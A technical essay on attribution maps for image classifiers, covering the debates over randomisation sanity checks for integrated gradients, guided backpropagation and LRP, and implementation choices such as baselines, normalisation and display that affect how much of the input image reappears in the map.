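Two of the three inventors of integrated gradients objected to an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which had compared only absolute values. In their reply, *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), they point out a second problem with using rank correlation on MNIST. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit are black, and with a black baseline integrated gradients gives them zero for any network. These shared zeros alone make two maps look similar. If a fraction q of the pixels is zero in both maps and the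 other values are positive and unrelated, the expected rank correlation is about

3q / (3q + (1 − q)²)

If two attribution maps are zero on black pixels and otherwise unrelated, the expected rank correlation between their absolute values is 0.86 when half the pixels are black and 0.98 when 80% are. Even two networks with nothing in common would therefore be expected to give a correlation near 1 on MNIST.

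Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test on 50 digits, using only the non-black pixels. The correlation of the absolute values dropped sharply once the output layer was random, then levelled off at about 0.4. They also multiplied the same digits by pairs of random vectors and got an average correlation of 0.424, so the remaining similarity was about what multiplying by the input produces on its own. When they kept the signs, the correlation dropped to zero.

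As the network's weights become random, its score for the original class falls, and additivity makes the sum of the integrated gradients attributions fall too. In Sundararajan and Taly's examples, the sum approached zero. Rescaling the maps for display hides this drop. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled theirs, arguing that a viewer can't usually see the sum anyway.

The two sides mostly disagree about whether the explanation is the numbers a method produces or the picture made from them. The numbers from integrated gradients depend heavily on the network's weights, so the method does not ignore the model. But people look at the picture, and a picture of the numbers' absolute values depends much less on the weights. Sundararajan and Taly accept that visualisation needs more work, and they tested only integrated gradients on MNIST.

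Kokhlikyan and colleagues later confirmed on Inception that the signed rank correlation falls to about zero after the first randomisation step, with or without the input factor. Without that factor, the DeepLIFT and integrated gradients maps also soon looked random. The researchers also repeated the test with shuffled labels on MNIST. The digit was visible in integrated gradients maps that included the input factor but almost disappeared from those that left it out.

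### Comparison with an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. The filter uses no network or training data, yet its output closely resembled some of the heatmaps. The most similar maps came from guided backpropagation and its variants, which had also changed least in the randomisation tests. When Adebayo and colleagues blanked out everything in a photograph except its edges, the guided backpropagation map looked much the same as before.

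Edges often coincide with the parts of an object that people consider important, so viewers can easily mistake highlighted edges for the reasons behind a classification. A map that highlights edges isn't necessarily wrong, since the network may well rely on them. The randomisation tests are better evidence because a random network can't have learned which edges matter.

### Guided backpropagation and image recovery

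The input factor can't explain why guided backpropagation maps look like the picture, because the method never multiplies by the pixel values. The cause is how it treats negative signals on the backward pass. The gradient, deconvolution (the DeConvNet method) and guided backpropagation differ only in what they let through at each ReLU:

| Input to the ReLU | Signal from above | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
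|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, show that discarding negative signals partially recovers the input image. They first analysed a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer, all with random weights. They proved that with enough filters, the guided backpropagation map is approximately the input image, regardless of the class being explained. The gradient map of the same network is random noise.

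About half of the random filters respond to any given patch of the picture, namely those whose weights point at least slightly in its direction (w·y > 0, where w is the filter and y is the patch). Guided backpropagation adds up the weights of these filters, each multiplied by a non-negative number. Across many filters, the components perpendicular to the patch cancel out, while the components along it are all positive and accumulate, so the sum looks like the patch. The gradient multiplies the same filters by positive and negative numbers in equal measure, so the components along the patch cancel out too.

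By this argument, the sum recovers the pattern of each patch but not its contrast. Halving the brightness of a patch leaves the same filters active, so the sum doesn't change. Faint details can therefore appear as strongly as prominent ones, which may contribute to the crisp look of these maps.

The recovery needs fewer filters when the filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that an error below 0.1 requires at most about a thousand 3 × 3 colour filters. A fully connected layer would need many more because each neuron takes the whole picture as input.

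Deconvolution ignores whether a ReLU was active, so in this simple network it adds up all the filters and gives noise. With max pooling, the signal goes back only to the neuron with the largest activation in each window, which usually responded to the patch. Deconvolution then behaves much like guided backpropagation, though less exactly, and Nie and colleagues suggest that this is why its maps contain odd textures.

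The result extends to deeper random networks, where the signals reaching the first layer are still approximately random with mean zero. Trained networks are harder to analyse because their filters cover only some of the possible patches. Patches that activate no filter drop out of the map, so the recovery is only partial. On a trained VGG-16 and a photograph of a tabby cat, the guided backpropagation and deconvolution maps were nearly the same for the predicted class and for randomly chosen classes, while the gradient map changed greatly.

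Discarding negative signals also removes real effects. In the saturating example, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), the signal passed back to the ReLU is always −1, because the score falls as the ReLU's output rises. Both methods discard this signal, so they give zero to both pixels at every input, even at (0.1, 0.1), where the gradient is correct. Sundararajan and colleagues list both methods as violating the Sensitivity axiom for this reason.

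### Does the task explain the failure?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the case against guided backpropagation partly reflects the choice of datasets. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a correct map for the trained network would highlight the digit. A map for a random network that represents the picture reasonably well might highlight it too. ImageNet photographs often have a single centred object, so they could have the same problem.

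In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, because it influences both the pictures and what the trained network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld therefore propose averaging the difference between the maps over several tasks t that could have produced the picture x:

Σ [map for the network trained on t − map for a random network] · P(t given x)

They then designed tasks in which the relevant part of the picture is known. In one, they combined a picture from one group of five ImageNet classes with a picture from another group, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group, which it did with about 77% accuracy. Its guided backpropagation map highlighted the espresso, while a random network's map covered both halves. In another, they added shapes to MNIST digits and trained one network to name the digit and another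 to identify the shape. Each network's map highlighted the part it had to classify.

These examples refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the weights, although Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye. They compared different networks on the same picture, not different classes in one network, so a method could pass their tests and still give nearly the same map for every class, which is what Nie and colleagues observed. The weights might determine which region of the picture appears in the map, while the detail within that region comes from the picture.

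Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge that their revised test is also easy to pass, since a clear difference on one task is usually enough. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation pass it, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

### Convergence to a rank-one map

Guided backpropagation was the main failure in the original tests, but Sixt and colleagues found that several versions of LRP also fail. The cause is a property of non-negative matrices. A rule such as LRP-α1β0 gives each of a neuron's inputs a non-negative fraction of that neuron's relevance. The fractions for a whole layer form a matrix, and multiplying the relevance at the top by one such matrix per layer gives the pixel values.

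Suppose that every layer has two neurons. Neuron 1 passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while neuron 2 passes on 40% and 60%. The matrix has rows (0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6). If explaining class A puts all the relevance on neuron 1 and explaining class B puts it all on neuron 2, the relevance changes as follows on its way down:

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B |
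|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) |

The two classes start with completely different relevances, but each layer shrinks the difference to 30% of its previous size. After four layers, their maps are almost the same. Every step still conserves relevance, so checking the sum would not reveal the problem.

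The product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, in which every column is a multiple of the same vector. Here both columns approach (0.571, 0.429). The result is a multiple of this vector, whatever relevance enters at the top, so the upper layers can change only the map's overall size and sign. Rescaling the map for display then hides the size.

The layers nearest the pixels have the most influence. In the example, the last matrix alone keeps the first pixel's share of a positive relevance of 1 between 0.4 and 0.7, regardless of the layers above it. Including the matrix before it narrows the range to between 0.52 and 0.61. Sixt and colleagues picture the matrix's columns as the edges of a cone that narrows with each multiplication. Their theorem covers any sequence of non-negative matrices that converges to a limit, provided the limit has no zero column and no two columns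 at right angles.

The second condition matters for convolutional networks because neurons that share no inputs have orthogonal columns, so relevance from distant parts of the picture mixes slowly. The map can converge within each area while the upper layers still control the relative brightness of different areas.

The guarantee does not hold when the matrices have negative entries. If every layer's matrix has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), for example, relevance vectors that start at (1, 0) and (0, 1) stay at right angles through any number of layers.

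### Which LRP rules are affected

Sixt and colleagues tested the methods on 200 images for each of three networks, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors, propagated each one down, and measured the cosine similarity between the results, which is 1 when the results point in the same direction.

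- **LRP-α1β0, the z⁺-rule and deep Taylor decomposition** converge, as the theorem predicts. For LRP-α1β0, the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.
- **LRP-α2β1** has negative entries, so the theorem doesn't apply, but it converged in practice. α = 5 and β = 4 gave weaker convergence on VGG-16 and considerable convergence on ResNet-50. Larger values avoid it but produce noisy maps.
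- **The basic rule** doesn't converge. In ReLU networks it is equivalent to gradient × input, which keeps the negative weights.
- **Composites** that use the basic rule in the fully connected layers and an αβ-rule in the convolutional ones converge only in the convolutional part. On VGG-16, randomisation changed the brightness of different areas but not the detail within them. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the composite did not solve the problem.

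Sixt and colleagues did not test the γ-rule. It keeps negative contributions, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but a large γ makes it almost the same as the z⁺-rule.

The strongest evidence comes from trained networks, without randomising any weights. In a trained VGG-16, the LRP-α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical on a photograph that contained both animals. Across the test images, the SSIM between the map for the correct class and the map for a random class was very close to 1 for the converging methods and 0.4 to 0.8 for the others. ImageNet photographs usually show only one class of object, which may be why few people had noticed this similarity.

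DeepLIFT passed all of these tests. Its Linear rule lets positive and negative contributions turn into each other, since a positive difference becomes a negative contribution when it passes through a negative weight. To check that this was the reason, Sixt and colleagues modified DeepLIFT to keep the two kinds separate, and the modified version converged, as their theory predicted. Whether a method passes therefore depends on whether it preserves negative contributions. Sarpong and Commey list failing the sanity checks as the typical failure of methods that modify the rules of backpropagation, but DeepLIFT modifies them too.

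Sixt's theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals, because a fixed matrix can't represent a step that depends on the signals' values. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes an explanation for both guided backpropagation and the methods the theorem covers, based on how closely the backward signals align with the input. It also covers RectGrad, a stricter variant of guided backpropagation, and claims to need milder assumptions than earlier theories.

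### What survives randomisation

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, defend some of the methods that do poorly in these tests. Binder and several co-authors helped develop LRP, so they have an interest in the outcome, but their arguments don't depend on it. They noticed that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradient-based methods in the randomisation tests, but better in tests that measure how much the prediction falls when the highest-scoring regions are blurred.

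They attribute part of this to SSIM, which favours noisy maps. SSIM includes the covariance between the two maps, which is zero on average if either map is random noise, so a method that generates random values gets an almost perfect result. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, so a low SSIM may reflect that noise as much as any dependence on what the network has learned.

Top-down randomisation also leaves much of the network intact until the last steps. If the trained lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no set of weights above them can make the score depend on it. A faithful map should therefore give that pixel no relevance before or after the upper layers are randomised. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of a VGG-16, randomised the rest, and found that LRP still highlighted faces, hats and the outline of a fish while leaving grass and water mostly blank.

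Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Binder and colleagues prove that when random weights combine a group of large activations with a group of small ones, the small group rarely contributes more. If the groups are the same size and their activations differ by a factor of ten, the small group contributes more in only about 3% of the cases in which the large group's contribution is positive. The areas that were most active in the last trained layer will therefore probably still dominate the map. But the sign of their contribution can change, so maps of absolute values exaggerate the similarity to the original map.

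Residual networks preserve even more of the signal when only one layer is random, because their shortcut connections carry it around that layer. In a ResNet-34, randomising one convolution barely changed the LRP map. The logits also remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a completely different map would have misrepresented the network.

These objections are convincing against ranking methods by how much their maps change, but they are not a defence of LRP-α1β0. Surviving activations might explain why its map looks similar after randomisation, but the method also gives almost the same map to a cat and a spaniel in an unaltered network that assigns them different scores, which surviving activations don't justify.

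Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the map, but recommend using the test only to check whether the map changes at all. They also suggest measuring changes only at pixels the network responds to, or leaving out the part of the explanation that passes through shortcut connections. Both refinements need to be adapted to the architecture, which would make the test less simple than the original.

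### How much a pass or a failure proves

Passing the test shows only that the maps depend on the network's weights. A program that used the weights to seed a random number generator and drew each pixel from it would pass almost perfectly while explaining nothing. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes the low similarity between maps before and after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but the network could still be relying on other regions.

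A failure is more informative, but its meaning depends on the measure and the task. A high correlation between absolute attribution values on MNIST may come mostly from black pixels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) adds that failing on one combination of method, network and task doesn't show that a method is insensitive to weights in general. A method that fails may still be adequate for some purposes. Sixt and colleagues give the example of brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where local low-level features are predictive and the scans contain no competing class.

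A failed test is much stronger evidence when a mechanism explains the failure, as one does for guided backpropagation and LRP-α1β0. The most harmful consequence is that the map barely changes with the class being explained. A user can check for this without randomising any weights, by computing maps for two classes on a picture that contains both. If the maps are nearly identical, they can't explain why the network prefers one class to the other.

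## Implementation choices that reduce the copying

Anyone who computes an attribution map for a photograph makes several choices that affect how much of the photograph reappears in the map. People often don't notice these choices because the software fills in defaults. One pixel from a dark object, with a brightness of 0.2 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), can illustrate several of them. A linear classifier gives the pixel a weight of −5, so brightening it would lower the score. Since the derivative is −5 everywhere, any change in the pixel's attribution comes from the choices, not the network.

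### Leaving out the input factor

The most direct remedy is to drop the factor xi − x′i from integrated gradients and show only the averaged derivative:

∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

With the factor and a black baseline, the example pixel gets 0.2 · (−5) = −1. Without the factor, it gets −5 at any brightness, including black.

With Captum's `multiply_by_inputs` option turned off, integrated gradients returns the averaged gradient. The option is on by default, as is the corresponding `multiply_activation` option described in *Attribution Methods*, part of the TruLens library's documentation. For DeepLIFT, the equivalent map shows the multipliers before they are multiplied by each pixel's difference from the baseline.

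Using the averaged derivatives without multiplying them by the input's difference from the baseline loses additivity. In the saturating example, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), with input (2, 2) and baseline (0, 0), the ReLU is active only on the first quarter of the path, so each derivative averages 0.25. Multiplying by the difference of 2 gives each pixel 0.5, which adds up to the score of 1, but the averaged derivatives alone add up to 0.5. They still satisfy the Sensitivity axiom. If only one pixel differs from the baseline, its averaged derivative times that difference equals the change in score, so the averaged derivative can't be zero when the score changes.

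Without the input-minus-baseline factor, integrated gradients produces a sensitivity map, averaged along a path rather than around a point as in SmoothGrad. Its values are in units of score per unit of brightness, so they can't be read as shares of the difference in score. Captum's convergence check compares the sum of the attributions with that difference, so it is only useful with the factor included. One can check the number of steps with the factor on, then turn it off.

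The main evidence for this choice is Kokhlikyan and colleagues' randomisation test on Inception. The test was small, but the mechanism is simple enough that the direction of the effect is not in doubt. Any edges from the picture that appear in the gradient itself will remain.

### Choosing a baseline

If an implementation keeps the factor, the baseline determines what it copies. Captum uses a baseline of zero for every input unless the user supplies one. *Captum*, the paper that introduced the library, lists black, white and the average of the two as common baselines for images.

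A black baseline gives dark objects little attribution, as with the black beetle in an example from *XRAI* (2019), a paper on pooling attributions into regions. It also misrepresents the example pixel, making its darkness look like slight evidence against the class. The table below shows the pixel's attribution under other baselines, assuming that the average brightness is 0.3 in its surroundings and 0.6 at its position across the training images.

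| Baseline | Baseline value at this pixel | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | −1 |
| White | 1 | 4 |
| Black and white, with the two maps averaged | 0 and 1 | 1.5 |
| Blurred copy of the photograph | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Uniform noise, averaged over many draws | 0.5 on average | 1.5 |
| Most distant image | 1 | 4 |
| Training images, averaged over many draws | 0.6 on average | 2 |

Each of the seven values is correct for its own comparison, and each comparison has its own artefacts. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* discusses most of these artefacts.

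The most distant image sets every pixel to black or white, whichever is further from its actual value. The input factor is then between 0.5 and 1 in size at every pixel, so no colour is invisible and a map of absolute values copies much less of the picture's brightness. But this baseline is a crude negative of the photograph, and Sturmfels and colleagues object that an image with so much information about the picture can't represent absence. The input factor also changes sign abruptly at mid-grey. A pixel of 0.49 is compared with white and gets a factor of 0.49 − 1 = −0.51, while a pixel of 0.51 is compared with black and gets +0.51. A smooth grey surface can therefore show a sharp edge in a signed map.

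A blurred copy of the image is a more natural way to remove information, but pixels similar to their neighbours barely change, so the map favours fine detail and tends to leave the inside of a uniform object empty. Uniform noise avoids this bias, but in any single draw some pixels land close to their real values and get almost no attribution, which leaves speckle in the map. Averaging over many draws removes the speckle.

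Averaging over baselines still leaves a blind colour in a linear classifier. The average of (xi − x′i) · wi over many baselines equals the pixel's difference from the average baseline times its weight, so a mid-grey pixel gets zero from uniform noise and also from the average of a black and a white map. In a deep network, the averaged derivative varies with the baseline, so the terms rarely cancel exactly. The path-sampled integrated gradients of Kamalov and colleagues doesn't remove the blind colour, because when the path starts from a black image, a black pixel stays black in every sampled baseline.

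### Expected gradients

Expected gradients, a method by Gabriel Erion and colleagues, uses real training images as baselines. Each sample takes a random training image x′ and a random α between 0 and 1, and computes

(xi − x′i) · ∂S/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′))

The attribution is the average over many samples. A pixel is important if it differs from its usual value in the training images in a way that affects the score. The values add up to the score minus the average score of the training images, so additivity still holds. However, Sturmfels and colleagues found that the sum converges more slowly than with a single baseline, because the sampling has to cover both the images and the path. With few samples, the outlines of individual training images can also appear in the map, since the factor xi − x′i contains them.

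Captum's closest method to expected gradients is Gradient SHAP. According to Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, Gradient SHAP adds noise to the input, picks a random point between the input and a baseline, and averages the product of the gradient at that point and the difference between input and baseline. With the noise set to zero and training images as baselines, the two methods are the same.

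To compare explanations against a known answer, Sturmfels and colleagues altered MNIST so that the brightness of the top left corner encoded the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. They trained a network on these images to over 99% accuracy, and removing the corner patch confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, while an edge detector highlighted the digit, which looks more sensible to a person. A black baseline could not have highlighted the corner for the zeros, because their corner is already black.

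They also compared the baselines on 1,000 photographs that an Inception V4 network classified correctly. For each baseline, they replaced the highest-ranked pixels with a mean value or with blurred versions and measured how quickly the logit fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also blurred the pixels, which suggests that a baseline has an advantage when the test removes pixels in the same way. In another test, they replaced a box around the centre of mass of each attribution map. All the baselines did about the same and only slightly better than random noise, perhaps because most photographs have their subject in the middle.

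Sturmfels and colleagues draw no conclusion about which baseline is best. They used 500 samples for every method, although single baselines need fewer, and they tried only one blur width. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* reports that expected gradients often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. This would follow from the formula if the background differs from typical training images and the network's derivatives there are noisy.

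### Blurring instead of fading

Another option is to change the path. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, propose Blur IG, which starts from a completely blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it. If Li(α) is the value of pixel i at blur level α, its attribution is

∫ ∂S/∂Li · dLi/dα dα, from α = ∞ to α = 0

This is still a path method, so the values add up to the original image's score minus the blurred image's score. The user doesn't have to choose a baseline colour, because a fully blurred photograph is roughly its own average colour.

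Blur IG replaces the fixed factor xi − x′i with something similar. When a picture blurs, each pixel changes at a rate proportional to the Laplacian, which measures how much the pixel differs from its immediate surroundings and is a standard tool for detecting edges. Blur IG therefore multiplies the network's derivatives by an edge map of the photograph at each level of blur. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients is biased towards colour and Blur IG towards shape. In their photograph of a baboon, integrated gradients with a black baseline emphasises light areas, while Blur IG emphasises the outline of the head and limbs. It is debatable whether this is an improvement, because people easily mistake highlighted edges for reasons.

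Xu and colleagues favour blurring because they think a perturbation should destroy features without creating new ones. Noise creates new light and dark spots, which they blame for spurious attributions in a photograph of a starfish. Under a few conditions, such as treating all directions in the picture alike, the Gaussian blur is the only filter that never strengthens an existing light or dark spot. Blurring breaks symmetry, however, because two pixels with the same brightness in the photograph and in the blurred baseline can change at different stages if their neighbours differ. Xu and colleagues reply that symmetry ignores where pixels are and makes little sense for pictures.

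One test of whether the blurred images are more natural used the last wrong label on each path, for 50 images from each of 100 classes. If the path is natural, this label should be close in meaning to the right one. The average distance between the two labels in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, was 8.59 for Blur IG and 9.17 for integrated gradients from a noise baseline. The difference was statistically significant but small. Its interpretation also depends on what counts as natural, since the usual last wrong label for a lemon was "ping-pong ball" with Blur IG and "jackfruit" with integrated gradients.

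They also compared the maps with human annotations, using boxes around objects in 9,684 ImageNet photographs and lesion outlines in 141 retinal images. The AUC below is the probability that a random pixel inside the annotation ranks above a random pixel outside it. F1 measures how much the map overlaps the annotation.

| Method | ImageNet AUC | ImageNet F1 | Retina AUC | Retina F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
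| Integrated gradients, black | 0.710 | 0.674 | 0.828 | 0.307 |
| Integrated gradients, noise | 0.709 | 0.674 | 0.827 | 0.344 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white | 0.729 | 0.681 | 0.818 | 0.296 |
| Blur IG | 0.738 | 0.693 | 0.831 | 0.293 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.742 | 0.715 | 0.817 | 0.249 |
| XRAI | 0.836 | 0.786 | 0.805 | 0.285 |

On photographs, Blur IG does slightly better than the other three versions of integrated gradients. On retinal images, it has the best AUC by 0.003 but a lower F1 than the other three. Averaging over black and white baselines improves the results on photographs but worsens them on retinal images. These scores don't measure whether the network used the annotated regions.

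One example comes closer to doing so. Blur IG highlighted the label on a carton of eggnog, whereas Grad-CAM and integrated gradients highlighted the top of the container. Xu and colleagues found that the network classified unlabelled containers of similar shape and colour as "water jug", so the label probably mattered to the classification.

### Letting the network choose the path

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, try to reduce the noise that builds up along the straight path where the score is flat. Large gradients there should cancel over the path but often don't, because gradients at neighbouring points are similar.

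At each step, Guided IG selects the 10% of pixels with the smallest absolute derivatives among those that haven't yet reached their final value, moves them towards the photograph and recomputes the gradient. Pixels with large derivatives move later, when their derivatives may have shrunk. The method is additive because it integrates along a path, but it is generally no longer linear, since two networks and their sum each get a different path. The steps for one picture also can't run in parallel, because each depends on the gradient at the previous one.

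Kapishnikov and colleagues report that Guided IG outperforms related methods in nearly every experiment and produces less noise outside the object. It effectively keeps the input factor, because every pixel changes from its baseline value to its actual value, and a pixel for which these values are equal receives zero attribution.

The rule for choosing pixels can also distort the shares. Suppose we make the second input in the saturating example slightly weaker:

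y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − 0.9·x2)

At (1, 1), integrated gradients gives 0.53 to x1 and 0.47 to x2. If Guided IG moves one input at a time, it starts with x2 because its derivative is smaller. This raises the score to 0.9 and leaves 0.1 for x1, so the input with the larger weight gets the smaller share. If the weight of x2 is 1.1 instead of 0.9, x1 moves first and gets the full attribution. Inputs that can substitute for each other are probably common in photographs, so this could matter in practice.

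Guided IG lets the user limit the problem by forcing the path through anchor points on the straight line. With many anchors, the result approaches ordinary integrated gradients, including its noise.

### What zero means after normalisation

Before a photograph reaches a network, the software usually subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation. For ImageNet, these are about 0.45 and 0.225 if brightness runs from 0 to 1. The example pixel's value changes from 0.2 to (0.2 − 0.45) / 0.225 = −1.11, and the derivative changes from −5 to −5 · 0.225 = −1.125. Gradient × input therefore changes from −1 to +1.25. The classifier and the photograph are the same, but the sign flips because zero now means mid-grey instead of black.

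Kindermans and colleagues trained a fully connected network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then built a second network with the same weights for the same digits with values from −1 to 0. Subtracting 1 from every pixel lowers each first-layer neuron's weighted sum by the total of its weights, so they added that total to the neuron's bias. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −0.5 and a bias of 0.1 gets a new bias of 1.6. With the bias included, its sum is 1.9 both at pixel values of 1 and 0.4 and at the shifted values of 0 and −0.6. Every activation, score and derivative is therefore the same in both networks.

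They argued that the explanations should also be the same, a requirement they called input invariance. Gradient, DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation maps met it because they depend only on activations and derivatives. Gradient × input failed. Integrated gradients passed with a black baseline, which was 0 for the first network and −1 for the second, but failed with a baseline of zero, which is black for the first network and white for the second. Deep Taylor decomposition also failed when its root point was zero.

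In the example, the shifted pixel has a value of −0.8, so gradient × input gives it −0.8 · (−5) = 4, the same value as with a white baseline. The shift can also vary from pixel to pixel. If we added the same drawing to every picture and adjusted the biases to compensate, the network would behave as before. But gradient × input would multiply each derivative by the picture plus the drawing, so the drawing could show up in every map.

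The experiment is a convincing argument against using zero without considering what it represents, but not against baselines in general. One zero baseline compares the image with black and the other compares it with white, so different results are to be expected. Choosing the baseline as a picture and normalising it in the same way as the photograph fixes the problem without giving up any axiom. For the example pixel, black becomes −2, and (−1.11 + 2) · (−1.125) gives −1 again. LRP's pixel rule achieves something similar by using the lowest and highest permitted pixel values.

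Leaving out the input factor prevents a shift in the input from changing the attribution, but a change of scale still affects it. The averaged gradient went from −5 to −1.125 when the software divided the input by the standard deviation. If all channels have the same divisor, the map looks the same after rescaling for display.

### Explaining one class against another

Captum can explain a model's output or any modification of it, so the user decides whether the score is a probability, a logit or a difference between logits. This choice is easy to overlook. The toy classifier in Captum's example ends in a softmax, so the attributions there explain a probability.

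Explaining the difference between two logits can reduce copying. Explaining a single logit avoids the shrinking derivatives of a confident softmax but doesn't reduce copying. Suppose a second class gives the example pixel a weight of −4. With a black baseline, the pixel gets −1 for the first class and −0.8 for the second, so its attribution for the difference is only −0.2. Parts of the picture that affect both classes equally disappear from the map, however bright they are. Because integrated gradients is linear, this map can be computed by subtracting the second class's map from the first's. Its values add up to the change in the log-odds between the two classes, and a different rival class would give a different map.

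The baseline can also come from the rival class. *GANMEX* uses a generative network to produce such baselines, and argues that uniform baselines are the reason some maps hardly change when the weights are randomized. Uniform baselines are only part of the explanation, because any baseline leaves an input factor that doesn't depend on the weights.

Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, combine a baseline from another class with a new score. They work with microscope slides of tissue, and their baseline for a tumour slide consists of patches from slides without tumours. In place of one logit, they explain the squared distance between all the logits f and their baseline values:

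(xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂/∂xi ‖f(x′ + α(x − x′)) − f(x′)‖² dα

The values add up to the squared distance between the logits at the input and at the baseline. If two logits change from (0, 0) to (3, −1), the total is 9 + 1 = 10. A change in any logit adds to this total, which isn't the score of any class. The total is also less contrastive than a difference between logits, because a function added to both logits doesn't cancel. If 2 is added to both logits at the input but not at the baseline, the probabilities stay the same and the total rises to 26.

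Vu and colleagues tested the method by starting with patches from the opposite class and replacing them with patches from the actual slide, in order from highest to lowest attribution. The score measures how soon the classifier labels the slide correctly. On breast cancer metastases, the contrastive method scored 0.950 with one classifier, compared with 0.891 for integrated gradients, but only 0.965 compared with 0.962 with the other. The gain was larger for one type of lung cancer, from 0.396 to 0.603 with the first classifier. For the other type, integrated decision gradients did better than the contrastive method with the second classifier.

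These results provide little evidence about the choice of baseline, because all the path methods used the same one. The plain gradient, which has no baseline, did about as well as integrated gradients in the breast cancer test. The results also provide little evidence about copying, because the inputs were feature vectors from a ResNet-50 rather than pixels, so there was no visible picture for the input factor to copy.

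### Removing the biases

*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) removes the network's biases instead of changing the attribution method. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every pixel value by a positive factor multiplies the score by the same factor, so the gradient is the same at every point on the line from zero to the image. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline averages the gradient along this line, so gradient × input gives exactly the same values and needs only one backward pass.

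Three networks were trained on ImageNet with and without biases. The last two columns show the average relative difference between gradient × input and integrated gradients.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without | Difference with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

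The small remaining differences come from approximating the integral. Hesse and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal, which is fair for VGG16, but ResNet-50's error rate rises by about a fifth, from 7.44% to 8.88%.

Deleting the biases from an existing network isn't enough, because the network has to learn its task without them. The saturating example, for instance, outputs 0 for all non-negative inputs once its two biases are removed. The method also requires layers that preserve scaling, such as ReLUs and max pooling, which rules out sigmoids and the attention layers of transformers.

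Removing biases makes attribution faster but does not reduce input copying, because the attribution is still multiplied by the input. The baseline is also always zero, which Hesse and colleagues acknowledge can produce misleading attributions for features near zero. The speed matters most when attributions are part of training, for instance to discourage a network from relying on the background. Hesse and colleagues estimate that training a ResNet-50 with expected gradients and 32 baselines would take about 130 times as long as with their method.

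### Displaying the map

A colour image has three attributions per pixel, which must be combined into one value for display. Suppose a pixel gets 2 for red, −1.5 for green and −0.5 for blue. The signed sum is 0, the sum of the absolute values is 4, and the largest absolute value is 2. Only the signed sum preserves additivity. Sturmfels and colleagues sum the channels and then take the absolute value, so opposite effects within a pixel still cancel, but the result doesn't show whether the pixel raised or lowered the score.

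Absolute values also make copying more visible, as the randomisation tests showed. A signed map needs two colours, plus a neutral one for zero. On dense photographs it can look like coloured noise, which may accurately reflect the method's result.

The usual next step is to clip the values. Sturmfels and colleagues cap them at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme pixels don't determine the colour scale. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, about 500 pixels then share the maximum brightness, and the rest become brighter relative to them. This makes faint structure easier to see, including faint copies of the photograph. Clipping should affect only the display, because the clipped values no longer add up to the difference in score.

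Summing signed attributions over a region reduces noise and preserves additivity. In the seven-pixel digit example, network A's map contained −0.6, 2 and −1.6 across the stroke. These sum to −0.2, so most of the apparent digit cancels. Taking absolute values before summing gives 4.2.

*XRAI* divides the photograph into segments of similar colour and texture, computes integrated gradients with black and white baselines, and builds a region by repeatedly adding the segment with the most attribution per unit of area. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, this raised the AUC of the underlying pixel map from 0.729 to 0.836 on ImageNet but lowered it from 0.818 to 0.805 on retinal images.

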